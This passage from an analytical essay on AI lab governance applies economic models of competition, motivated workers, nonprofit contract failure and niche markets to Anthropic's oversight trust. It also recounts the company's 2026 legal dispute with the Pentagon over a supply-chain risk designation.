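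Anthropic's defense is that a careful lab can improve its rivals' conduct only by competing with them. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had sought a "race to the top on safety" by showing that a lab could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and that it remained true to that vision. In September, responding to Coxon's resignation, the company had claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry," according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

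There is evidence for a race to the top. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed it. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on these policies. Anthropic also says its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and some other companies now use similar filters.

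But a lab could afford these measures. Anthropic said its current safeguards came at a reasonable cost, and none of these examples required a rival to give up a profitable release. Less cautious conduct has also spread. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. This fits Shleifer's argument, although government pressure or a change of mind could also explain it.

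The critics are right that Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise before a rival's conduct had forced it to. The effect on Anthropic's own conduct is harder to judge. The old promise had an escape clause, and Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so the company might have released the same models under either policy.

### Whether rivals take up what a checked lab gives up

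Anthropic's reasoning resembles Fried and Reiter's argument against relying on mission guardians. They call firms with such guardians "guarded" and expect "unguarded" firms to rush to take any profitable opportunity that a guarded firm gives up for its mission. They conclude that one or two guarded firms will do society little good unless guardians become common throughout the industry.

This argument is most convincing when rivals already have equally capable models. Someone planning to attack a power grid needs only one model that can help. If two labs already sell one, a delay by a third barely protects the public. Rivals also need enough computing power to serve the customers who leave the lab that delays. Dewatripont and Tirole show that if firms compete by choosing how much capacity to build, one firm's more ethical conduct doesn't lead its rivals to produce more. A lab whose data centers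 are full could not take over another lab's business until it had built or rented more.

A leading lab can delay a dangerous capability across the whole field by holding it back, but only for as long as its lead over the runner-up. If the lab is six months ahead and waits two months, nobody else can offer the capability during that time. If it waits a year, the runner-up will offer it after six months.

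Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the runner-up is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to twelve months behind. A two-month delay by the leader then postpones the capability by an average of 1.8 months, and a twelve-month delay postpones it by only six. A short delay by the leader is therefore much more effective than Fried and Reiter's argument suggests, but the same delay by a lab in third place achieves almost nothing.

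These figures assume that the runner-up keeps working at the same speed. It might speed up if the leader's customers and investors moved to it, or slow down if it had been learning from the leader's products.

Displacement also depends on the kind of harm. Suppose each of five labs has a 2% chance a year of catastrophically losing control of an AI system. The chance that at least one does is 9.6% a year. If one lab reduces its own risk to zero and the others change nothing, that chance falls to 7.8%. The benefit shrinks only if the careful lab's business moves to rivals and makes their accidents more likely.

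A delay can do lasting good if it produces a safeguard that other labs adopt. In its policy, for example, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's protection if it is significantly better than Anthropic's own and could be matched at a similar cost. Anthropic does not commit to delaying a release while it does so.

### Slowing down together

In its policy, Anthropic also promises to delay any model that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case that the model was safe, or until Anthropic no longer had a significant lead. This would capture most of the benefit of a unilateral delay, but would not help if a rival were close.

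The policy also covers the case where every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic would then delay until it could match their precautions. This resembles the outcome in which both labs wait, but it requires every competitor to meet the standard. If each of four rivals had a 70% chance of meeting it, independently of the others, all four would do so only 24% of the time. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they had. OpenAI made a different conditional promise in its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

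According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), Anthropic proposed in June 2026 a global system for temporarily suspending frontier development, provided that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development if necessary. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies released new flagship models and filed to go public in the same fortnight. The game predicts this behavior from labs that sincerely want to wait but expect their rivals not to, so it need not be hypocritical, even though it looks that way.

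Dario Amodei then called on the industry to "pace the frontier," meaning to coordinate to slow AI progress. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will host outside evaluators even if other labs don't, but will take the other steps only if the whole industry does.

Some commentators suspect such calls are meant to promote AI stocks or shut out competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that Amodei was already worried about an arms race in 2017, when he worked at OpenAI. That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who outlined a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win.

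Even if Amodei is sincere, critics can fairly ask how much Anthropic is doing to bring about the conditions it says it needs. Nate Soares, who signed the November statement, makes this argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). Soares is unsure whether it can be moral to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely, but argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion from Anthropic's own reasoning and think the company should push harder for regulation.

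Labs that want to wait together also face antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Customers could see a joint delay as an agreement to limit supply. Felstead argues that fear of an investigation may deter labs from cooperating on safety even when doing so would be legal. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on September 18, 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

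Legal risk makes waiting less attractive even to a board that cares about safety. If a joint delay exposed each lab in the game to an expected $3 billion in legal costs, the board would wait only if it saw at least a 40% chance that its rival would wait too, up from 31%. A law requiring both labs to wait would remove that risk and the need to guess what the rival would do. Each lab would then earn $9 billion instead of the $10 billion it earns when both release, so a lab run only for profit would still have a reason to lobby against the law.

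## Researchers who prefer a constrained employer

A lab that delays a release while its rival goes ahead loses customers, but it may find hiring easier. Some researchers want an employer that takes safety seriously. If they accept lower pay or do better work there, the lab recovers part of what its overseers cost it. Anthropic has attracted and kept researchers better than its main rivals, but it is much less clear that its Long-Term Benefit Trust is the reason. Its researchers also got strong models to work on and shares in a company whose valuation rose 24-fold in 20 months.

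### A model of motivated workers

The economists Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, asked how an employer should pay workers who care about what it does, such as doctors, teachers or soldiers. In their model, an employer hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort, e, is the probability of success. The employer cannot observe effort, so it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. A worker who shares the employer's mission also gets satisfaction from success, worth θ in money. Effort becomes steadily more tiring, so the worker chooses

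e = b + θ

A dollar of satisfaction produces as much effort as a dollar of bonus, and the employer gets it for free.

How the employer uses this advantage depends on the worker's other offers. If those are poor, and success is worth π to the employer and θ to the worker, the employer's best bonus is (π − θ)/2, or zero if θ is greater than π. While the employer pays a bonus, half of any extra motivation goes into a lower bonus and half into more effort. If the worker has good offers elsewhere, the employer has to match them. The worker then works as hard as they would at another firm, and the employer takes the whole benefit as a lower bonus.

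Workers also sort themselves among employers by mission. A worker and an employer who share a mission always produce more together than a mismatched pair, so when missions don't match, some worker and employer would both gain by switching to each other.

When profit-seeking employers compete for scarce workers, an employer with a mission can match their offers only if

θ + π_m ≥ π_p

Here π_m is the value of success to the mission employer, and π_p is its value to the profit-seeking employer. In words, success must be worth at least as much to the mission employer and its worker together as to the profit-seeking employer.

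Suppose a successful research project is worth $8 million to an unchecked lab. Delays reduce that to $7 million at a checked lab, but the researcher values the checked lab's mission at $2 million per success. If fixed wages are negligible, competition forces the unchecked lab to pay the whole $8 million as a bonus. The checked lab can get the same effort with a $6 million bonus, because the mission makes up the other $2 million, and it keeps $1 million. If the researcher valued the mission at only $500,000, the checked lab would have to pay $7.5 million to match its rival's offer and would lose money.

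Besley and Ghatak cite studies of American hospitals in support. For-profit hospitals relied more on performance bonuses for managers than nonprofits did. Nonprofits tied top managers' pay more closely to financial results as managed care made their markets more competitive. Both findings fit the model, but nonprofits may also use weaker bonuses because it is hard to measure how well they serve their mission.

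### What the advantage has to pay for

An AI lab comes out ahead by being checked if this sum is positive:

mission advantage = pay saved + value of extra output − cost of the constraint

A constrained lab probably saves little by paying researchers less. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that Anthropic's average employee cost it $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 million a year. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that computing and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion over the same three months, nearly six times the wage bill.

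If Anthropic's staff would want 25% more to work at an otherwise identical lab without checks, Anthropic is saving $425 million a quarter. That is about 4% of its computing bill and 2.5% of its revenue, so a constraint that cost a larger share of revenue would outweigh the saving. Using a mission to attract people can also be expensive. Rijo reports a $2.0 billion non-cash charge that quarter for the company's donation-matching program. If the program is partly a way of recruiting people who want to give money away, it cost far more than the hypothetical discount saved.

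The discount will also matter less if spending on computing keeps growing faster than staff. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's computing spending grows by a factor of four per year. Its research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year (a factor of about 2.5), according to figures in Nolan (2026), *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. If both trends continued, the rest of the staff grew as fast as research and engineering, and pay per person stayed the same, the wage bill would fall from 17% to about 11% of the computing bill within a year.

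Most of the advantage therefore has to come from what researchers produce. A team that got the same results with 10% less computing would save Anthropic almost $1 billion a quarter, more than twice the hypothetical pay discount. Nolan describes the people with the experience to train and improve frontier models as a relatively small group whose work can determine how fast a lab advances. A governance check could recover its cost by attracting a few of them whom the lab would otherwise have missed.

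Besley and Ghatak's model cannot show how large that gain would be, because all its workers are equally able. In a market as competitive as this one, the model's matched workers also try no harder than anyone else. The argument for a large advantage depends on the extra assumption that the most capable researchers care more about the mission than the rest do.

### Who stays and who moves

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) compared retention across labs using a database of more than 650 million professionals. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the figure for Anthropic covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023 and counts those still there two years later. Nolan reports a later analysis by the British firm Zeki, which used public information in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs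 at ten companies.

| Lab | Outside check | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | No | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

The retention figures do not match the differences in governance. DeepMind, with no outside check, kept its staff almost as well as Anthropic, while OpenAI did little better than Meta. The Anthropic employees in the sample had also joined before September 2023, when the company made the announcement that Hwang and Lund cite for the trust. Anthropic may have told recruits about its plans earlier, but the trust's published terms cannot have attracted these employees.

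Zeki's ratios favor the checked labs, but differences in growth alone would produce much of the gap. If two labs each lost 10% of their staff a year, and one grew 152% and the other 27% (DeepMind's rate), the first would hire about 16 people for every departure and the second about four.

Moves between labs are more informative. Fortune (2025) reported SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. SignalFire thought some of this was unsurprising, since Anthropic was the "hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, long-serving team. The OpenAI comparison is weak evidence that engineers prefer a lab with a check on its power, because both labs had one. At most, it could mean that engineers trusted Anthropic's check more.

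In Zeki's data, 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta, the lab with the least checked leader, drew nearly as many as Anthropic. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, moved from DeepMind to Anthropic in June 2026, when an empty seat had left the company's trust without its board majority.

Five current and former DeepMind employees explained the departures to Nolan. They mentioned cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Nolan does not list oversight among the reasons.

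Accounts from people who left DeepMind support the idea that researchers care about an employer's mission. DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research and reorganized around Google's products. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and then had to build products. In Besley and Ghatak's terms, the employer changed its mission and lost workers who had matched the old one. But the mission they valued was open-ended science, which is different from safety and has nothing to do with who can overrule the chief executive.

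### Offers refused in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta was recruiting for its new Superintelligence Labs, and Mark Zuckerberg often approached researchers at rival labs in person. According to OODA Loop, Dario Amodei declined to match Meta's offers, saying it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. He added that Anthropic's employees were staying anyway.

If the chief executive's remark is accurate, researchers were giving up a great deal of immediate pay, as a strong sense of mission would lead them to do. But a chief executive has every reason to say that staff are loyal, and the remark does not include the number of offers made and refused, which is needed to calculate a refusal rate.

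Staying also turned out to be lucrative. Sacra puts Anthropic's valuation at $183 billion in September 2025, and the company was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed in November 2026. An engineer who held $5 million of shares throughout would have ended up with about $41 million, or somewhat less because Anthropic issued new shares. Someone who cared only about money and expected even half that growth could sensibly have refused an extra $10 million from Meta.

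People who accept high offers don't always stay. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left in September 2026, after one year.

### A taste for safety and a taste for checks

A researcher may want to work on safety without wanting anyone to oversee the lab's founders. Besley and Ghatak argue that if an employer could commit itself to a mission by contract, it would gain nothing from becoming a nonprofit. Nonprofit status helps only when workers fear that their employer will later divert the mission. Those fears make it harder to recruit motivated people, which is an argument for having a board of trustees guard the mission.

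A check attracts staff only to the extent that it makes them more confident in the lab's future conduct. Isolating its effect requires comparing the checked lab with a founder-controlled lab that has the same mission.

In the earlier example, the project is worth $8 million, or $7 million after delays by overseers, and the researcher values the mission at $2 million. If the researcher thinks founders have a 40% chance of abandoning the mission when nobody can stop them, and a 10% chance when somebody can, then success is worth $9.2 million at the founder-controlled lab and $8.8 million at the checked one, counting the mission at its expected value. Both labs could outbid a lab with no mission, but the founder-controlled lab could bid the most. The checked lab could match its bid only if the researcher believed the check reduced the chance of abandonment by at least 50 percentage points.

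The people who have left checked labs over safety do not seem to have much faith in outside checks. Hwang and Lund recount that the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021 were concerned about AI safety. They left a company that a nonprofit's directors fully controlled, then the strongest formal check at any major lab, and evidently did not expect that check to be enough. Anthropic eventually had a trust, but its founders also kept a large share of the power. More researchers who seemed concerned about safety left OpenAI after its 2023 crisis, and the companies that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati later founded have no mission guardians.

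An ordinary engineer has to trust the people who run the lab, and so may value a check on them more than founders do, who can choose to trust themselves. If many others left over safety, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026, a lab would lose staff if its check failed, and its leaders would have a commercial motive to keep it working. One resignation is weak evidence that many would leave, particularly at a lab that was hiring 22 people for every departure the year before.

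A sharper test would be to track what staff do when a lab changes its governance but not its pay or research, as OpenAI did with its restructuring in October 2025 and Anthropic did with its new share structure a year later. If researchers value checks, more of them should leave, or fewer should accept offers, after a change that weakens oversight. Resignations after a change in safety policy, such as Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause, would suggest that researchers value safety instead.

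### After the shares become liquid

Anthropic's employees could sell some shares even before the listing. Sacra reports a $5 billion to $6 billion share sale in February 2026, open to current and former staff. Three of the conditions behind the company's retention record have changed now that the public can trade the shares.

Staff who leave can sell their shares more easily, so fewer people will stay just to wait for a sale. New recruits are also joining a company worth about $1.5 trillion. Another 24-fold rise would take it to $36 trillion, so they have less reason than earlier recruits to accept low pay in the hope of a fortune. If Anthropic still keeps people who have better-paid offers, the mission will be a more plausible explanation than it was in 2025.

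Employees who have sold shares are also richer. Besley and Ghatak assume that workers have no wealth and value each extra dollar equally. A researcher with $20 million in the bank may care less about the next million than about the purpose of the work, which would make the mission a stronger motive. But that researcher can also afford to leave and start a company. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that many more people than usual were leaving DeepMind to do so, often taking friends with them. Those who stay and keep their shares lose money whenever overseers make a costly decision, so wealth could reduce their support for the trust even as it increases their commitment to the mission.

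### When AI does more of the research

Labs are already spending heavily on AI agents that work alongside their researchers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, OpenAI's researchers each use about $600 worth of AI a day, and some use more than $7,000, which is $150,000 and $1.75 million over 250 working days. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this use had recently been doubling about every month. If that continued, the average OpenAI researcher's AI use would take just over three months to become as expensive as the average Anthropic employee.

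Automation could shrink the mission advantage quickly. Suppose a lab's well-matched researchers are 10% more productive, and each extra 1% of research progress is worth 1% of revenue. The lab also saves 2.5% of revenue on pay, and its governance check costs 5%. If half of research progress depends on the researchers, the lab is ahead by 2.5% of revenue. If automation reduces that share to a quarter, the lab breaks even. If it reduces the share to a tenth, the lab is behind by 1.5%, even though its staff are as committed as before.

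But progress can depend on people who do very little of the work themselves. A researcher who chooses the right experiment for a thousand agents has more influence than one who runs the experiment by hand. Philip Trammell, whose argument Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarizes, disputes the assumption in standard growth models that doubling the number of "virtual researchers" always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Research is hard to divide, coordinate and recombine. This suggests that good judgment about the whole project will stay valuable for some time, though AI may eventually supply it too. The job market does not yet show people becoming dispensable. SignalFire (2026) found in June that the collapse in engineering jobs many had feared from AI coding tools had not happened.

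Automation would also weaken staff's threat to leave, which helped OpenAI's employees bring Altman back in 2023. If AI agents did most of the research, a board could dismiss a chief executive with less fear of a walkout, but founders who wanted to weaken a check could also ignore researchers who threatened to resign over it.

If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's founders need their employees' votes to overrule the trust, employees could still withhold those votes when their labor was no longer scarce. That protection would be weaker if people lost their votes when they left the company, because management could then influence who could vote by deciding whom to keep.

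## Customers and governments that pay for trust

Most of a lab's customers cannot see how it behaves internally, as its staff can. A hospital can check whether a model's summaries are accurate, but not what the lab does with patients' records or whether it skipped a safety test. If such buyers pay more to a lab whose leaders can be overruled, they help cover the cost of that oversight. Such buyers exist, but they have little way to tell whether a lab's overseers do anything. And in 2026 the US Department of Defense excluded Anthropic's models from its systems because of limits the company had placed on their use.

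### Contract failure

In 1980, Henry Hansmann explained why nonprofits exist with his theory of contract failure, which applies when buyers cannot judge what they are getting. Hwang and Lund give the example of a patient in an emergency, who has no time to compare hospitals. Hansmann also discussed parents who pay for college, a "complex and subtle service" whose quality a seller can cut without the buyer noticing. The people who control a nonprofit are not allowed to pay themselves its profits, so they gain less from cheating, and buyers have a reason to prefer nonprofits.

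*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) cites evidence that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives than nonprofit ones. Sedatives are a cheap way to keep patients calm, and a visiting family may not be able to tell a sedated patient from a contented one.

Ellman (1982) objected in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* that contract failure describes the situation of donors much better than that of customers. A donor who pays to feed people in a distant country never sees the meals, whereas a customer receives what they bought. An AI lab's customers can likewise judge at least part of what they pay for.

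*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) rejects the theory altogether. Providing poor quality takes less effort as well as less money, so a nonprofit's managers can cheat to get more leisure even if they can't pocket the savings. Buyers also can't use the nonprofit form to pick out honest sellers, because dishonest and inefficient sellers give up even less than honest ones do by adopting it. The point about leisure is weaker for AI labs, where people who skip a safety test probably want to release a model sooner rather than to work less. The point about dishonest sellers applies well to AI labs, because a founder who expects the trustees never to refuse anything gives up very little by appointing them.

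### A founder who gives up profit to be believed

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, even a selfish founder might choose to run a nonprofit. The founder picks the legal form, takes payment for the product and only then decides how good it will be. No court can verify its quality. The founder of an ordinary company keeps the profit as cash, while the founder of a nonprofit can spend it only on perks, such as a better office or longer vacations.

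Suppose good quality costs $2 million to provide and poor quality costs $0.5 million. For the founder, the guilt or lost reputation from selling poor quality is as bad as losing $1 million. In an ordinary company, cutting quality saves the founder $1.5 million, so the founder cuts it. In a nonprofit, the founder can take the saving only as perquisites. If a dollar of perquisites is worth 50 cents to the founder, the saving is worth only $0.75 million, so the founder keeps quality high. Buyers foresee both decisions and pay the nonprofit more.

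| Price for good quality | Price for poor quality | Founder's gain, ordinary company | Founder's gain, nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $7 million | $5.5 million | $4 million |
| $10 million | $4 million | $2.5 million | $4 million |
| $20 million | $14 million | $12.5 million | $9 million |

In general, the founder chooses a nonprofit if

(b + m)(q_n − q_f) − (c_n − c_f) > (1 − d) × π_n

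q_n and q_f are the quality that a nonprofit and an ordinary company would provide, and c_n and c_f are what that quality costs. Buyers pay m for each unit of quality, the founder suffers b for each unit withheld, and a dollar of perquisites is worth d. The nonprofit's profit is π_n. The left side is what the founder would gain by committing to higher quality, and the right side is what the founder loses by taking profit as perquisites. If good and poor quality differ by one unit, the left side is 5.5 in both the second and third rows, but the right side rises from 4 in the second row to 9 in the third.

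Buyers in the third row care as much about quality as those in the second, but the business is so profitable that the founder would rather keep the cash. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. OpenAI's history is broadly consistent with this, since the company removed the cap on its investors' profits as the business became more valuable.

The promise also fails if the founder can collect buyers' money and then convert the nonprofit into an ordinary company. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law made such conversions hard enough for nonprofit status to be fairly credible. Anthropic's trust gives the company's customers less assurance if, as Mowshowitz concludes, the founders and employees can together overrule it.

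Anthropic's trust also differs from nonprofit status because the founders and employees own shares and so still gain from cutting corners. The trust can protect customers only if trustees without shares use their power over the board to prevent this. Glaeser and Shleifer mention a similar safeguard, a governing board whose members cannot enjoy perquisites or have no interest in them.

### Which buyers of AI need reassurance

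Unlike the buyers Hansmann describes, a programmer whose coding model writes code that fails its tests can try another lab's model the next day. Glaeser and Shleifer use the same reasoning to explain why there are nonprofit hospitals but no nonprofit doctors, since patients can easily get a second opinion from another doctor. Where buyers can switch, competition and reputation usually protect them well enough.

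A bank that sends confidential records to a lab can write limits on their use into the contract, but it may never learn that the lab broke them. It also cannot test for a fault that appears once in ten million requests. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump under the skin may be in a worse position than the bank, because they cannot judge the answer or the company and have no lawyers to read the contract.

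These buyers want protection from bad advice, unreliable models and misuse of their data. A trust that guards humanity's long-term interests might do little about any of those. It might even make the service worse for them, for example by delaying a model they want.

Buyers could also rely on certification. Diamond sellers are not nonprofits, but Glaeser and Shleifer point out that the Gemological Institute of America, which certifies many diamonds, is one. Its nonprofit status may reassure buyers that sellers cannot easily corrupt it. If AI customers trusted an independent evaluator in the same way, a founder-controlled lab could get its models approved without letting anyone overrule the founder.

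Customers also have to know about a trust before it can attract them. According to Hwang and Lund, a Swiss charitable trust owns Rolex, and a trust is the only shareholder of the Guardian newspaper's parent company. The Guardian's ownership is relevant to whether commercial pressure shaped a story, which readers cannot check for themselves. Buyers learn little about a watch from Rolex's ownership, and most have probably never heard of the trust. Hwang and Lund also cite a 2008 study by Anup Malani and Guy David, who looked at whether nonprofits mention their status in their advertising and argued against the idea that it signals quality.

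Even customers who read Anthropic's charter learn only about its legal form. They could not have learned from it that the trust lacked its board majority for more than four months in 2026, and they cannot learn from any document whether the trustees would refuse a founder. Customers who want evidence of restraint will learn more from what the company does when restraint would hurt its business.

### Specialists beside large generalists

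Customers who care about restraint might keep a checked lab in business even if most buyers are indifferent. In organizational ecology, which studies populations of organizations much as biologists study species, a population's niche is the set of conditions in which it can survive. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Hannan and Freeman proposed that organizations change so slowly that competition and selection explain much of what others had attributed to adaptation. AI labs do not fit that premise well, since they rewrite their charters every few years, but the idea of a niche does not depend on organizations being slow to change.

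Dobrev, Kim and Carroll (2002), in *The Evolution of Organizational Niches*, distinguish a population's fundamental niche, where it could survive if it had no competitors, from its realized niche, the part that competitors leave to it. Every bank that worries about its data might be in a checked lab's fundamental niche. If Google offers those banks equally convincing guarantees, the lab's realized niche could be very small.

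Glenn Carroll's theory of resource partitioning (1985) explains how specialists can survive in an industry dominated by large firms. Generalists, which serve a wide range of customers, compete for the center of the market, where customers are most numerous and large-scale production is cheapest. Most of them fail. The survivors grow, but together they cover less of the market than the original generalists did, because reaching everyone the failed firms served would cost too much. Specialists can then serve the customers at the edges.

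American carmaking shows how severe competition for the center of the market can be. Dobrev and colleagues report that more than 300 carmakers were operating fifteen years after the industry began. Just before the Second World War, more than 90% of the producers from the start of the century had failed or left. Much later, Japanese firms entered with small, cheap cars, where the big American firms were weak, and grew stronger there before competing more directly.

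In American brewing, small specialists returned after large firms had come to dominate the industry. As George (2002) recounts, the United States had 43 brewing firms in 1983, and a leading book on business strategy used the industry as an example of high barriers to entry. By mid-2000 there were more than 1,400 firms. Most of the newcomers were small craft brewers, and customers valued who made the beer as well as how it tasted. The small firms kept growing although the large brewers also made specialty beers, which were sometimes as good and more consistent. Some large brewers hid their connection to their own specialty labels. In Hong Kong, however, people associated home brewing with uneven quality and poor hygiene, so an identity that attracted American buyers would have put off buyers there.

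A checked lab might similarly attract customers who think a founder-controlled rival's promises are only marketing. But a frontier lab can't start with small batches as a good brewery can, because it has to pay for a model close to the best in the world before it can serve its first customer. Growth can also undermine a specialist's appeal. UC Davis' *Research Offers Caution for Craft Breweries* describes a dangerous middle ground between mass producers and small specialists. In it, Anand Swaminathan, who studied the industry with Carroll, says expansion is "a self-defeating exercise" if a brewer owes its success to its identity. Anthropic, which is worth $1.5 trillion and counts Amazon and Google among its largest shareholders, would have trouble presenting itself as a craft producer.

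### How large the niche has to be

Suppose a lab sells only to customers who value its checks. It can pay for frontier models if

niche share × market size × margin ≥ fixed cost

Market size is what all customers spend on AI in a year. The margin is the fraction of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, and the fixed cost is what the lab spends on research and training regardless of how much it sells. With a fixed cost of $40 billion and a margin of 50%, the lab needs $80 billion in revenue to break even, which is 40% of a $200 billion market or 8% of a $1 trillion market.

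| Fixed cost and price | Share needed of a $200 billion market | Share needed of a $1,000 billion market |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion, ordinary price | 40% | 8% |
| $40 billion, customers pay 10% more | 33% | 6.7% |
| $200 billion, ordinary price | Impossible | 40% |

These figures are invented, but the fixed cost is realistic in scale. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic would spend about $39 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, though part of that goes to serving customers and would grow with sales.

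The second row measures the share at ordinary prices. For each dollar of service at the old price, a customer who pays 10% more contributes 60 cents toward fixed costs instead of 50. That helps, but market growth helps far more. The last row shows that it gets no easier to survive in the niche if the cost of frontier models rises as fast as the market, as it might if each lab has to match the largest rival's training budget.

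A checked lab does not have to rely only on customers who value the check. If its models are good enough to win 30% of a $200 billion market from customers who don't care about governance, those customers cover $30 billion of the fixed cost. Customers who value the check then have to supply only another 10% of the market. Companies with outside checks can also win ordinary customers on a large scale. Hwang and Lund cite a figure that puts foundation-controlled companies at more than 70% of Denmark's stock market value, far more than buyers who care about foundations could support.

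### What business customers respond to

Anthropic's recent sales suggest that its customers care more about its models than about who oversees them. Mowshowitz puts growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 45% over the previous quarter, which was disappointing by the company's standards. Mowshowitz attributes this to people's dislike of several Claude models, the impressive quality of OpenAI's Astra, and problems with data retention in Anthropic's Fable model. Others blamed a seasonal dip.

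The trust lacked its board majority throughout that quarter, but Mowshowitz's explanation does not include this. Customers may not have valued the majority, or may not have known it was missing. Either way, they were not paying much for it. However, this is one commentator's reading of one quarter, and a small group of buyers who cared about the trust could have stayed without visibly affecting sales of $17 billion.

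Data retention is the item on Mowshowitz's list that comes closest to contract failure, because customers cannot see what a lab does with the data it keeps. But they can read the lab's terms and choose a rival with better ones. Glaeser and Shleifer expect nonprofits where customers find it hard to change suppliers. A slowdown so soon after a rival's strong release suggests that many AI customers don't find switching hard. Switching may become harder as companies build their daily work around one lab's agents, and a promise about the lab's future conduct would then be worth more to them.

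### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the court's account of what followed. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept the term, but Anthropic refused on February 26.

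On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the designation unprecedented. President Donald Trump also banned Anthropic across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

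Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing.

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under one of them, a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed there on March 9. It challenged the designation made under the other law before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. She temporarily blocked that designation on March 26, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the Washington court.

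The Washington court was less sympathetic and refused in April to suspend the designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" during the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the seller could justify the designation.

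The two courts reached opposite results within a month. In August, Lin struck down the designation before her, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation." On September 25, the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

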